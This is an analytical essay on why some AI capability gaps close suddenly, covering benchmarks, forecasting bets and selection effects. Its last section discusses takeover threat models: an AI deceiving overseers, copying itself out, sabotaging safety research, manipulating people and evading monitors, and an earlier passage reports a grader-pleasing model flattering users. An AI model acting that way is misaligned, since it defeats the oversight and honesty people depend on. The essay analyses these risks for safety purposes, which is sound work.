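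METR has since tried to avoid the problem by giving everyone the same task and varying only the model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic released the two models only about four months apart. The pilot suggests that better models help the people using them, at least on a task with an obvious measure of success. It doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

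METR's assessment of Anthropic looked for effects across a whole company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI assistance, and says the figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR measured progress largely by scores on tasks with clear answers, so the finding is good evidence that AI helps build systems that do well on tests, but weaker evidence that those systems do better at messier work.

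### Why work lags behind tests

Turning a job into a test removes much of what makes the job hard. The test's author decides what counts as success, gathers the necessary information and removes anything a grader couldn't mark. An employee often has to do all of this first. The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects well, including things that probably nobody had written down, and an AI tool lacked that knowledge.

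Long projects are difficult because mistakes build on one another. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a work week, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person that long. At 80% reliability, its time horizon would be only about one working day if the ratio METR found for earlier models still holds.

Someone also has to find the failures, which takes time when errors matter. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but not all of the gain reached the firms' software output. With AI agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers commented more and a larger share of changes needed revision. Checking had become the bottleneck, so further improving coding alone would help such a firm less than the test scores suggest.

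Jobs also include tasks that no computer-based test covers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that these tasks are only part of most jobs. Mollick also finds the remaining gaps harder to describe now that they are no longer mainly simple errors.

Partial success may be worth little. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would reject or revise work that met 65% of its requirements. As with contest problems that take many steps, a small gain on each requirement can greatly raise the chance of meeting them all. A model could therefore improve for a long time without taking over a task, then take it over quite quickly.

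## Explanations of which weak spots close

By late 2026, AI systems could win unfamiliar games and write perfect olympiad proofs, yet the best systems misread a third of clock faces and produced work that Epoch AI would reject. Researchers have offered several explanations of why some weak spots close and others stay open. The most useful cases for judging these explanations are those where their predictions differ.

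### Four explanations

One explanation is checkability. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that a task is easier to train an AI system on the easier it is to check. Wei lists five properties that help:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A checker can handle many solutions at once.
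4. Its verdict closely tracks the solution's real quality.
5. It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

Fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon has all five properties. Inventing a diet has hardly any of them, because anyone can propose a diet in a minute but testing it takes years. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years, and to become much better at checkable tasks than at others.

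Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly thinks a system learns well by practice if it can restart the task, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he thinks AI will eventually automate everything, and that how easily a task can be checked mainly affects when AI automates it. He says progress also depends on what developers choose to put into training, and gives the jump in chess ability from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as an example.

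ARC Prize adds a condition about knowledge. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that reasoning models can reliably automate a domain, "with no new science needed", if their pretraining data covers it well enough and the task gives feedback that a program can verify. This claim covers only domains that meet both conditions. But *ARC-AGI-3* also describes AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, as bound to knowledge of the domain, which implies that models should do badly in new domains. Since gathering knowledge and building checkers costs money, the foundation expects industry to start with the domains that offer the best returns.

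A third view is that a single general ability drives most test scores, so weak spots should close together as it rises. Epoch AI assumes something like this for convenience in its capabilities index. ARC Prize's organisers came close to this view in December. Faisal reports that they attributed both success on ARC-AGI-3 and recent AI proofs of famous mathematical problems to the "same capability toolkit" of goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration.

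Finally, some gaps may exist because AI systems lack a component, such as fine vision or lasting memory. If so, more of the usual training should help little until someone builds the missing component. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models lack proper models of the world. In August 2025 he pointed out that GPT-5 still had trouble following the rules of chess.

Wei's essay and ARC Prize's conditions both came after the jump on AIME, so AIME isn't much of a test of either. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test, because nobody knew its results when Wei and ARC Prize made their claims.

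### Contest answers and written proofs

All four explanations fit AIME. Its answers are easy to check, the web has plenty of contest mathematics, and one can call reasoning training either a rise in general ability or a new component.

*Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems whose solutions the solver can check, such as code that comes with tests, from problems that only someone with an answer key can check. AIME problems are of the second kind. A model taking the exam has no key, but the developer had keys to thousands of similar problems during training. So checking answers during training can improve a model's performance on a task even if nobody can check its answers in use.

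Olympiad proofs are harder to explain. In early 2025, neither ordinary programs nor AI markers could grade them reliably, so under ARC Prize's conditions they should have remained a weak spot for lack of exact feedback. Chollet and colleagues count the 2025 IMO gold medals as evidence for their conditions, although the winning systems wrote ordinary prose that no program could verify exactly.

Checkability better explains the order of events, since the weak spot in proofs closed after the one in AIME problems, but the delay was only about ten months. Wei allows for this by pointing out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing, for instance, an answer key or software tests. That is true, but it makes Wei's law harder to refute, and impossible to refute if every task that closes is found afterward to have had a good enough checker. The law yields a real prediction only if someone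 says in advance how hard the checker will be to build.

### Training with written grading criteria

Developers have tried to build such checkers by giving an AI grader a written list of criteria, often called a rubric. In an invented medical example, advising urgent care might be worth 5 points, naming the likely cause 3, asking about medicines 1 and using plain language 1. With weights *w* and a value *c* of 1 for each criterion that the reply meets and 0 otherwise, the reward is

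reward = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ ÷ Σ *w*ⱼ

A reply that meets every criterion except the second gets 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. Training then works as it does with exact answers, using this score in place of a 1 or a 0.

Gunjal and colleagues tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards*, published in July 2025. On a set of medical questions, their best method scored up to 28% higher, in relative terms, than training with a grader that gave each reply only an overall mark.

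The most relevant result for olympiads is DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2*, from November 2025. DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in proofs and grade the proofs against written criteria, and added a check on whether the alleged faults were real. It then trained a second model to write proofs that the first would accept. With a lot of test-time compute, the system reached gold level on the 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. So an imperfect checker can be good enough for proofs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published enough about their July systems to show whether they used the same approach.

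The method has also worked for writing research plans, a task much further from mathematics. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, from December 2025, Goel and colleagues extracted research goals and grading criteria from published papers and used them to train a model to write plans. Experts preferred its plans to the original model's for 70% of the machine-learning goals. However, they judged only the written plans, which may still fail when carried out.

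A model can also learn to please the grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang et al., 2025) describes a model that began opening its replies with compliments to the user and praising its own answers.

Anthropic's 17-point gain on Epoch AI's staff tasks in autumn 2026 suggests that AI can improve quickly at work graded against written requirements. But Anthropic has not said how much of its training used written criteria, so it is unclear whether such training caused the gain.

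### Unfamiliar games

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for ARC-AGI-3. Its games have all five of Wei's properties. A program can check immediately whether the player has won, wins can be ranked by the number of actions taken, and the designers built the software to run at 1,000 frames per second or more. The checkability explanation therefore predicts that this weak spot would close early. But each game is meant to be new to the player, so ARC Prize's stronger claim implies that the games would stay hard.

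GPT-6 Astra beat them about five months after the foundation published that claim. OpenAI may have trained it on many other invented games, which would have given it some knowledge of the domain. But if practice on different games counts as knowledge of a new one, the condition excludes very little.

The evidence for a single general ability is mixed. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness explained only part of the low score. Several scores then jumped together in one release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports near-perfect results on ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4 and a hacking test called ExploitBench.

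The gains were very uneven, though. Under the simple logistic model described earlier, a rise in one general ability should add the same amount to the log odds of success on every test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 3.0 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.1 |
| OSWorld 2.0, operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% | 0.3 |

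Scores rise more steeply with ability on some tests than on others, and Astra also took about half as long on each OSWorld task, which is not reflected in its score. Even so, a ninefold difference is hard to explain by one ability alone.

There is good evidence that missing components held back GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games nearly tripled with OpenAI's memory settings. Zeng and colleagues raised its score to 95.35% without changing its weights. Their harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program and use that program to plan. Some of that gain, though, came from rerunning games on which it had scored lower.

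However, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness without either addition. A stronger model could evidently make up for much of the missing memory by taking better notes. The offline contest isn't evidence of a single missing part either, since Frieder credits a top-ranked score to many complementary choices.

### Marcus's reading of GPT-6 Astra

Marcus draws a different lesson from Astra's notes. For nearly a decade, he has campaigned for AI that combines neural networks with symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly so that a system can reason with them step by step. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now builds and uses such models.

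ARC Prize quotes a plan from one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. When another harness let it run code, Astra wrote four separate programs for a maze game to find a route, deal with guards, predict patrols and check its predictions against what happened.

This is good evidence that symbolic models are useful for such games, but weaker evidence that someone has to build them in. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions no symbolic component. ARC Prize had also seen similar notes from other models, though they were less precise and less dense. If ordinary training produced the shorthand, a neural network learned to do something Marcus thought it needed help with. Marcus could fairly reply that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system works.

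*Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, an older post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, questions whether world-modelling is a separate skill. It argues that people have only messy habits of thought, which resemble a tidy formal model when they work well. On that view, training may be able to improve an AI's habits of thought without adding a separate world-modelling component.

Marcus thinks it is unknown how robust Astra's ability is. He expects Astra to do best in domains where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended work. Wei predicted something similar, and Epoch AI's November results for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, are consistent with Marcus's expectation.

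### Visual perception and open-ended work

Clock reading is the weak spot that checkability explains worst. A program could draw a million clocks showing known times and score each answer by its error in minutes. Yet clock reading began to improve much later than contest mathematics. Karpathy's point about developers' choices may explain the delay, since there is little money in reading clocks, but those choices aren't among Wei's five properties.

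ARC Prize's conditions may explain this case better if pretraining data rarely records exactly where things are in a picture, but nobody has measured whether that is true. The missing-component explanation is also plausible, although clock-reading scores have since risen a great deal without any announced change in how models process images. A single general ability is a poor explanation, because GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 but only 53.6% of the everyday scenes in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*.

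Checkability and ARC Prize's conditions both predict slow progress on open-ended work, and progress has been slow so far. The TasteVal runs with a hidden scoring method are weak evidence for the same prediction. General ability does not easily explain why two models with nearly equal scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index performed so differently on Epoch's staff tasks.

### Predictions compared

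This table gives a plain version of each prediction. For general ability, it assumes that tasks people find easy should close first.

| Weak spot | Checkability | ARC Prize's conditions | General ability | Missing component | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME answers | Early | Early | Early | After reasoning training | Jumped in 2024 |
| Olympiad proofs | Later than AIME | Open | Later than AIME | Unclear | Gold level in 2025, full marks in 2026 |
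| ARC-AGI-3 | Early | Open | Early | Open without memory | Closed in six months with memory; 62.7% without |
| Visual perception | Early | Open if knowledge is thin | Early | Open until vision improves | Late and uneven |
| Open-ended work | Late | Open | With other expert work | Unclear | Mostly open |

Checkability predicts best, getting four of the five cases roughly right and clearly missing one. It does better still with Karpathy's addition that developers must also want to train on the task, but this makes the prediction harder to use because outsiders seldom know what developers are training on. The missing-component explanation is the hardest to score, since people usually identify the missing component only after someone has found a fix.

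Visual perception could also provide the best test of these explanations. A developer could take an existing model, leave the part that processes images unchanged, and train it on millions of generated clocks, mazes and tangled lines with exact answers. If the model stayed well below people even on those kinds of picture, it would probably lack a component. If it mastered them but not new kinds of visual puzzle, that would favour ARC Prize's view that models depend on knowledge of the domain. If an otherwise identical model without the extra training caught up anyway as its mathematics and programming improved, a general ability would be the better explanation.

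## Selection effects in generalising from closed weak spots

Weak spots seem to close sooner on tasks that a program can check, and researchers also find these tasks the easiest to turn into benchmarks. The weak spots with a published record are therefore probably not typical, and generalising from them is likely to overstate how many weak spots close. The size of this selection effect depends on how people come to notice weak spots.

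### How weak spots get noticed

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. They had a language model match the benchmark tasks to kinds of work, and people who checked a sample of the matches agreed with about 90% of them. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. They estimated that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved management. For legal work, the figures were 70% and 0.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "methodological convenience", since benchmark designers prefer tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results. If weak spots do close more often on easily checked tasks, this preference makes closure look more common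 than it is.

A benchmark also attracts training effort, which makes the weak spots it measures more likely to close. An unmeasured weak spot may stay open only because nobody is working on it. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, suggest that the big companies' models did poorly on audio mainly because audio was a low priority, and note that a start-up, Sesame, had much better voice models. A gap like that could close soon after a large developer makes it a priority.

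People then choose which measured gaps to talk about. The news reports a jump from 5% to 88% but not a score that has hardly moved, so someone who follows AI through the news will hear about a disproportionate number of closures. People who doubt AI progress often do the reverse and share the latest embarrassing failure.

Two other habits of test designers make AI look weaker than it is. One is replacing saturated tests. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap that the ARC series measures "definitionally a moving target". An average ARC-AGI-1 task takes a person about 30 seconds, and an ARC-AGI-2 task takes about 300, so the second test was also harder for people. If designers replace every test that AI passes, there will always be a well-known test that AI fails, as long as people can do anything that AI can't. The existence of such a test is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI is improving.

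The other habit is building tests from questions that models got wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of questions of some kind, and a designer tries 1,000 of them and keeps the 50 the model got wrong. The model then starts at 0% on a test of something it nearly always does well. *Humanity's First Exam*, the November 2026 test of simple questions, used a milder filter, keeping only questions that some earlier model had failed. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Anson Ho deliberately chose tasks that should be hard for current AI. That is a sensible way to find bottlenecks, but the resulting failure rate doesn't apply to Ho's whole job.

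These errors don't cancel out, because they affect the answers to different questions. Replacing tests and collecting failures make AI's current weaknesses look greater than they are. Choosing which weaknesses to measure, train for and recount exaggerates how often a weakness goes away.

### A worked example with 40 weak spots

Suppose AI systems have 40 weak spots. Twenty are checkable, and 80% of those close within some period. The other twenty are hard to check, and only 20% close. Researchers have built benchmarks for 18 of the checkable ones and 2 of the others.

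| | Checkable | Hard to check | Expected closures | Closure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 18 | 2 | 14.4 + 0.4 = 14.8 | 74% |
| Unmeasured | 2 | 18 | 1.6 + 3.6 = 5.2 | 26% |
| All | 20 | 20 | 16 + 4 = 20 | 50% |

In this example, 74% of the weak spots measured by benchmarks closed, compared with 26% of those nobody measured and 50% overall. Someone who generalised from the benchmarks alone would greatly overestimate how often other weak spots close, even if every benchmark result were accurate.

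The difference between the measured and unmeasured rates is

(checkable share of the measured − checkable share of the unmeasured) × (closure rate of checkable tasks − closure rate of the others)

Here that is (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.48, or 48 percentage points. The bias is small if either difference is small. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Measured | All | Unmeasured |
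|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 50% | 26% |
| Benchmarks cover 12 checkable tasks and 8 others | 56% | 50% | 44% |
| Benchmarks cover 10 of each | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The closure rates are 55% and 45% | 54% | 50% | 46% |
| 36 of the 40 tasks are checkable | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Having a benchmark adds 10 points to a task's chance of closing | 84% | 55% | 26% |

The fourth row matters most for the next few years. If written grading criteria make open-ended tasks nearly as easy to train for as tasks with exact answers, the two closure rates will move closer together. The bias would then shrink even if researchers kept building the same kinds of benchmark.

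Retelling can add a further error. Suppose people hear of 90% of the measured gaps that closed but only 30% of those that stayed open. They will hear of about 13.3 closures and 1.6 open gaps, and will think that about 90% of gaps close.

In principle, one can correct for the mix of tasks by estimating separate closure rates for easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks and applying them to the unmeasured tasks. But the estimate for hard-to-check tasks would rest on two cases. If each has a 20% chance of closing, and the rate for easy-to-check tasks is known to be 80%, the correct figure for the unmeasured tasks is 26%. However, there is a 64% chance that neither case closes, which would give an estimate of 8%, and a 32% chance that exactly one does, which would give 53%. A few more benchmarks for hard-to-check work would therefore be more informative than another dozen in programming.

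### Gaps with no closing date yet

Another error is to estimate how long gaps last by averaging only the closed ones. This estimate is too short because it leaves out many of the longest-lasting gaps. A gap that has been open for 20 months will last at least that long, but nobody knows how much longer. Statisticians call this right-censoring.

The table applies this to seven well-known benchmarks. Several have no agreed human level, so the table uses a score of 85% as a proxy for closure. For benchmarks that have not reached 85%, the last column runs to the date of the latest score used here.

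| Benchmark | Launched | First score of at least 85% | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | Sep 2026 | 6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Jul 2025 | Jun 2026 | 11 |
| ClockBench | Sep 2025 | None: 66.7% in Sep 2026 | More than 12 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | Apr 2026 | 13 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | None: 74.2% in Nov 2026 | More than 22 |
| MATH | Mar 2021 | Sep 2024 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | Dec 2024 | 61 |

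The April date for ARC-AGI-2 comes from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), which lists GPT-5.5 at 85.0%. Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2 gives the score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

The five tests that reached 85% took an average of 26.6 months. A simple correction assumes that an open test has the same chance of closing in any month. The best estimate of the average duration is then the total time under observation divided by the number of closures:

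(6 + 11 + 12 + 13 + 22 + 42 + 61) ÷ 5 = 33.4 months

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of tests still open without assuming a constant chance of closure. At each closure, the calculation uses only the tests still under observation. One of seven closed at 6 months, which leaves 86% open. One of the remaining six closed at 11 months, leaving 71%. ClockBench then drops out of the count because it has been observed for only 12 months. One of the remaining four closed at 13 months, leaving 54%. The share first falls below half at the next closure, at 42 months, so that is the estimated median. For the five closed tests alone, the median is 13 months.

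Seven tests are too few to make 42 months a serious forecast. Without ClockBench, the share still open at 13 months would be exactly half. The result also depends on what counts as closure. In ARC Prize's standard harness, scores on ARC-AGI-3 had reached only 81.2% after about eight months, and counting it as open raises the first estimate from 33 months to 42. All seven tests are also famous, and the correction accounts for tests that are still open, but not for how the tests were chosen.

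Censoring can also create a false impression that gaps are closing faster. A test launched in March 2026 can appear on a list of closed tests in December only if it closed within nine months. Any list of closed tests will therefore show short durations for recent ones, even if tests aren't closing any faster. This can't explain why the three ARC tests reached 85% in 61, 13 and 6 months, because they are the only ARC tests launched so far. But it is a good reason to distrust similar trends based on assorted closed tests.

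A larger sample has the same problem with unfinished cases. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks that were between 1 and 114 months old. They found that 29 (48%) had saturated and that older ones were more likely to have done so, so the share that eventually saturates will probably be higher. The sample consists of tests that people still use and report. A benchmark taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, which excludes tests that were never widely adopted.

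Saturation, as they define it, also differs from closure. Their index measures how hard it is to tell the top five models' scores apart. On a 400-question test, it is about 0.95 out of 1 if the first and fifth models score 92% and 90%, and about 0.98 if they score 42% and 40%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that models can bunch together at low scores without solving the task. So the share of these 60 weak spots that has closed could be lower than 48%.

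### The Marcus and Brundage bet

The best remedy for most of these errors is to list the tasks, a deadline and a rule for judging success before anyone knows the results, and then report on every task. This stops anyone from dropping the failures or replacing the tasks that AI has mastered.

Marcus has made several public bets of this kind. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk's optimism about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he is right, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage would need a 91% chance of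 winning to break even financially.

Nobody has officially judged any of the tasks yet. The last column gives a provisional reading of the evidence in December 2026.

| Task | Human level required | Provisional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Probably met |
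| Write engaging obituaries without invented facts | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Partly met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | Unclear |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Expert | No good evidence |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Best in the world | No good evidence |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Best in the world | No good evidence |
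| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Best in the world | Arguably met |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Best in the world | Close |

On this reading, AI gets at most four of the ten, even if the partly met and close entries count in full. Brundage needs at least four more in just over a year.

The strongest case is scientific discovery, since OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, while GPT-6 Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. This division of work matters because the bet does not allow ten completely separate systems to share the work. The judges would have to decide whether the result is "paradigm-shifting", as the bet requires.

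Astra's work on that proof also suggests that the last task is within reach. In April the best score on ArXivLean, a related test, was only 17%, according to The Aggregate Digest. But the bet requires success on all 20 papers, from different areas of mathematics, and one success doesn't show that AI can do this.

ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence about the video-game task because its players have to work out unfamiliar rules for themselves. But its games are turn-based, with no time limit on moves, while "almost any new video game" includes many that require quick reactions or navigating a three-dimensional world.

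Marcus counts differently, writing in a September 2026 post that no AI had, to his knowledge, succeeded at any of the ten. The post is reproduced in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. Marcus is correct that no judge has declared a success, but his count probably understates what AI can do, because he and Brundage told the judges to consider whether a task is feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has tried it. They suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Someone replying in the same thread questions the human levels, arguing that most people would find the supposedly ordinary tasks harder than Marcus expects.

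Brundage may well lose the bet. In an early forecast, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chances at 83%. Forecasts for related questions on the same page gave AI much higher odds of completing individual tasks by 2030, including 99% for answering questions about a novel. Three of the tasks require prize-winning work and most of the others require reliability, so AI could become very useful at nearly all of them and still complete fewer than eight.

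### The ability profile in *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth 10 points. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of tests on people, so the list depends little on what AI happened to be good or bad at. GPT-4 scored 27 points and GPT-5 scored 57.

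| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Provisional reading, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Nearly closed |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Closed |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Closed |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Probably closed for text |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Unclear |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Open |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Probably open |
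| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Narrowed |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Unclear |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Unclear |

All ten gaps existed in GPT-4, and two had closed by GPT-5, about two and a half years later. The total shortfall fell by 41%, from 73 points to 43. So a list compiled without looking for closures shows few complete closures and a lot of partial progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores only for those two models, so the last column is inferred from other tests. The three reasoning points GPT-5 lost were for finding hidden rules and adapting to feedback, and the later ARC results are direct evidence about both. GPT-5 scored zero on the part of memory retrieval that tests for made-up facts, and leading models were still badly overconfident on hard questions in May 2026. Astra is about twice as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol at operating a computer, but OpenAI doesn't compare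 either model's speed with a person's.

Long-term memory storage is the most important gap left. Hendrycks and colleagues would not give a model credit for fitting everything into a very long prompt, because they consider this a "capability contortion" that hides the weakness. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott predicted that ordinary engineering would close all the other gaps, but that this one needed a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. Two months later, Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave an 80% chance that some system would score at least 8 out of 10 on long-term memory storage by the end of 2028.

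A total score can hide such a gap. Reynolds (*From Checklists to Clusters*, 2025) objects that equal weighting lets a system earn nine points for speed while remembering nothing from one session to the next, and asks whether anyone should call that general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total could mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile. Reynolds's objection also applies to counting closed gaps, since "two gaps out of ten" gives every ability equal weight.

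### What other lists add

By August, AI had met or probably met three of Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026, all among the five that Cotra had considered likely. Planned Obsolescence based these verdicts partly on AI models' opinions.

Lists of numerical thresholds have fared better. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes a bet whose milestones included a score above 90% on MATH by January 2026, and o1 reached that score more than a year early. Ren and Khoja gave a 90% chance that by March 2027, AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people at least eight hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February 2026. The worked example predicts this difference, because thresholds on existing tests cover only tasks that somebody has already found a way to measure.

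Fixing a list in advance therefore does not make it representative. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks on purpose, partly to keep the bet from depending on advances in hardware, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skills and touch. A random draw would produce a better list. Wang and colleagues' taxonomy contains 5,806 job tasks that involve a computer. A researcher could pick 40 at random, drop those that AI can already do, set a human standard for the rest and have people in each occupation judge the results once a year. If all 40 were weak spots and half closed, the estimated closure rate would have a margin of error of about 15 points. That is imprecise, but the 74% estimate in the worked example was off by 24 points, with nothing to indicate the error.

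### ARC as an obstacle named in advance

There is good reason not to treat ARC as a case picked after the fact. Chollet published the test in 2019 because AI could not do it, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes it as having been a durable benchmark until 2024. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* uses the first two ARC tests as evidence of weaknesses that would keep AGI far away. Before launching the third test, ARC Prize expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. If AI can overcome an obstacle that well-informed people chose because it looked lasting, other obstacles may also be less lasting than they look.

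This answers the objection that only successes get retold, at least for ARC. It is also a reason to doubt people's intuitions about which weaknesses are deep. It does much less to answer the objection about checkability, because a program can mark every ARC puzzle and game exactly, and closures are common among tasks like that, even though ARC's was a surprise.

The three ARC tests are also closer to one case than to three, since the same foundation designed them around related ideas and the same companies trained for them. Chollet's original prediction was also partly right, because scaling up the methods of 2019 was not enough. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest base models, without the reasoning step, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But it is a mistake to infer from this that no new method will arrive soon.

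Estimating how often such barriers fall requires counting the others that people named alongside ARC. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues listed five barriers to AGI: abstract reasoning as ARC measures it, an intuitive grasp of physics in videos, memory for spatial navigation, made-up facts, and continual learning. Fourteen months later, only the ARC barrier has clearly fallen. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, estimates a success rate as (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2). This gives 67% from ARC alone and 29% from all five barriers. The long-run rate may be higher than 29%, because the other four have had little more than a year to fall.

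## What sudden closures mean for takeover scenarios

One common reason to doubt that AI could soon take power from people is that a takeover would require several abilities at once. A hostile system would have to plan over months, work reliably enough that one mistake didn't ruin the plan, deceive the people overseeing it, and act in the physical world. If so, a lasting weakness in any of these would block a takeover, even by a system that outperformed people at everything else. But this argument holds only while the weakness lasts, so it is less reassuring if weaknesses can close suddenly.

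### The prerequisite argument

Anthropic relies partly on this kind of reasoning in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which assesses the danger from misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, explains the case. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, sabotaging safety research or undermining decisions in a government. Part of its case is that a model would have to get many things right to succeed by any of these routes, and that current models aren't capable enough.

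The post's author considers this more of a heuristic than an argument. A long list of steps protects people only while models are unreliable at them. A modest drop in the error rate per step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success, as it can with contest problems that take many steps.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out which steps were still missing. According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the study, the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, meaning copies running without the company's permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

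A missing ability blocks a takeover only if every route needs it. Of the four, physical action is the easiest to doubt as a barrier, because a system could pay or trick people into acting for it. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mention an incident this summer in which an Anthropic agent manipulated people. Some scenarios hardly involve the physical world. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress others, in which case the people using it could supply whatever abilities the AI lacked.

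The other reply is that the missing ability could arrive with the next model. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard harness, and two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives an older example from Go. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest.

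Answers to competition mathematics problems and ARC puzzles can be checked exactly, so AI's sudden progress on them is weaker evidence that it could improve as suddenly at plans that take months to judge. Deception may be more like these tasks, because a model in training could get quick feedback on whether a monitor had caught it.

### The chance that several gaps close together

Suppose a takeover needs three abilities that AI now lacks, and each has a 50% chance of reaching the necessary level within a year. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If a single cause drives all three, either all of them reach that level or none do, and the chance is 50%. Two people who agree on the odds for each ability could therefore differ by a factor of four on the chance of AI having all three within a year.

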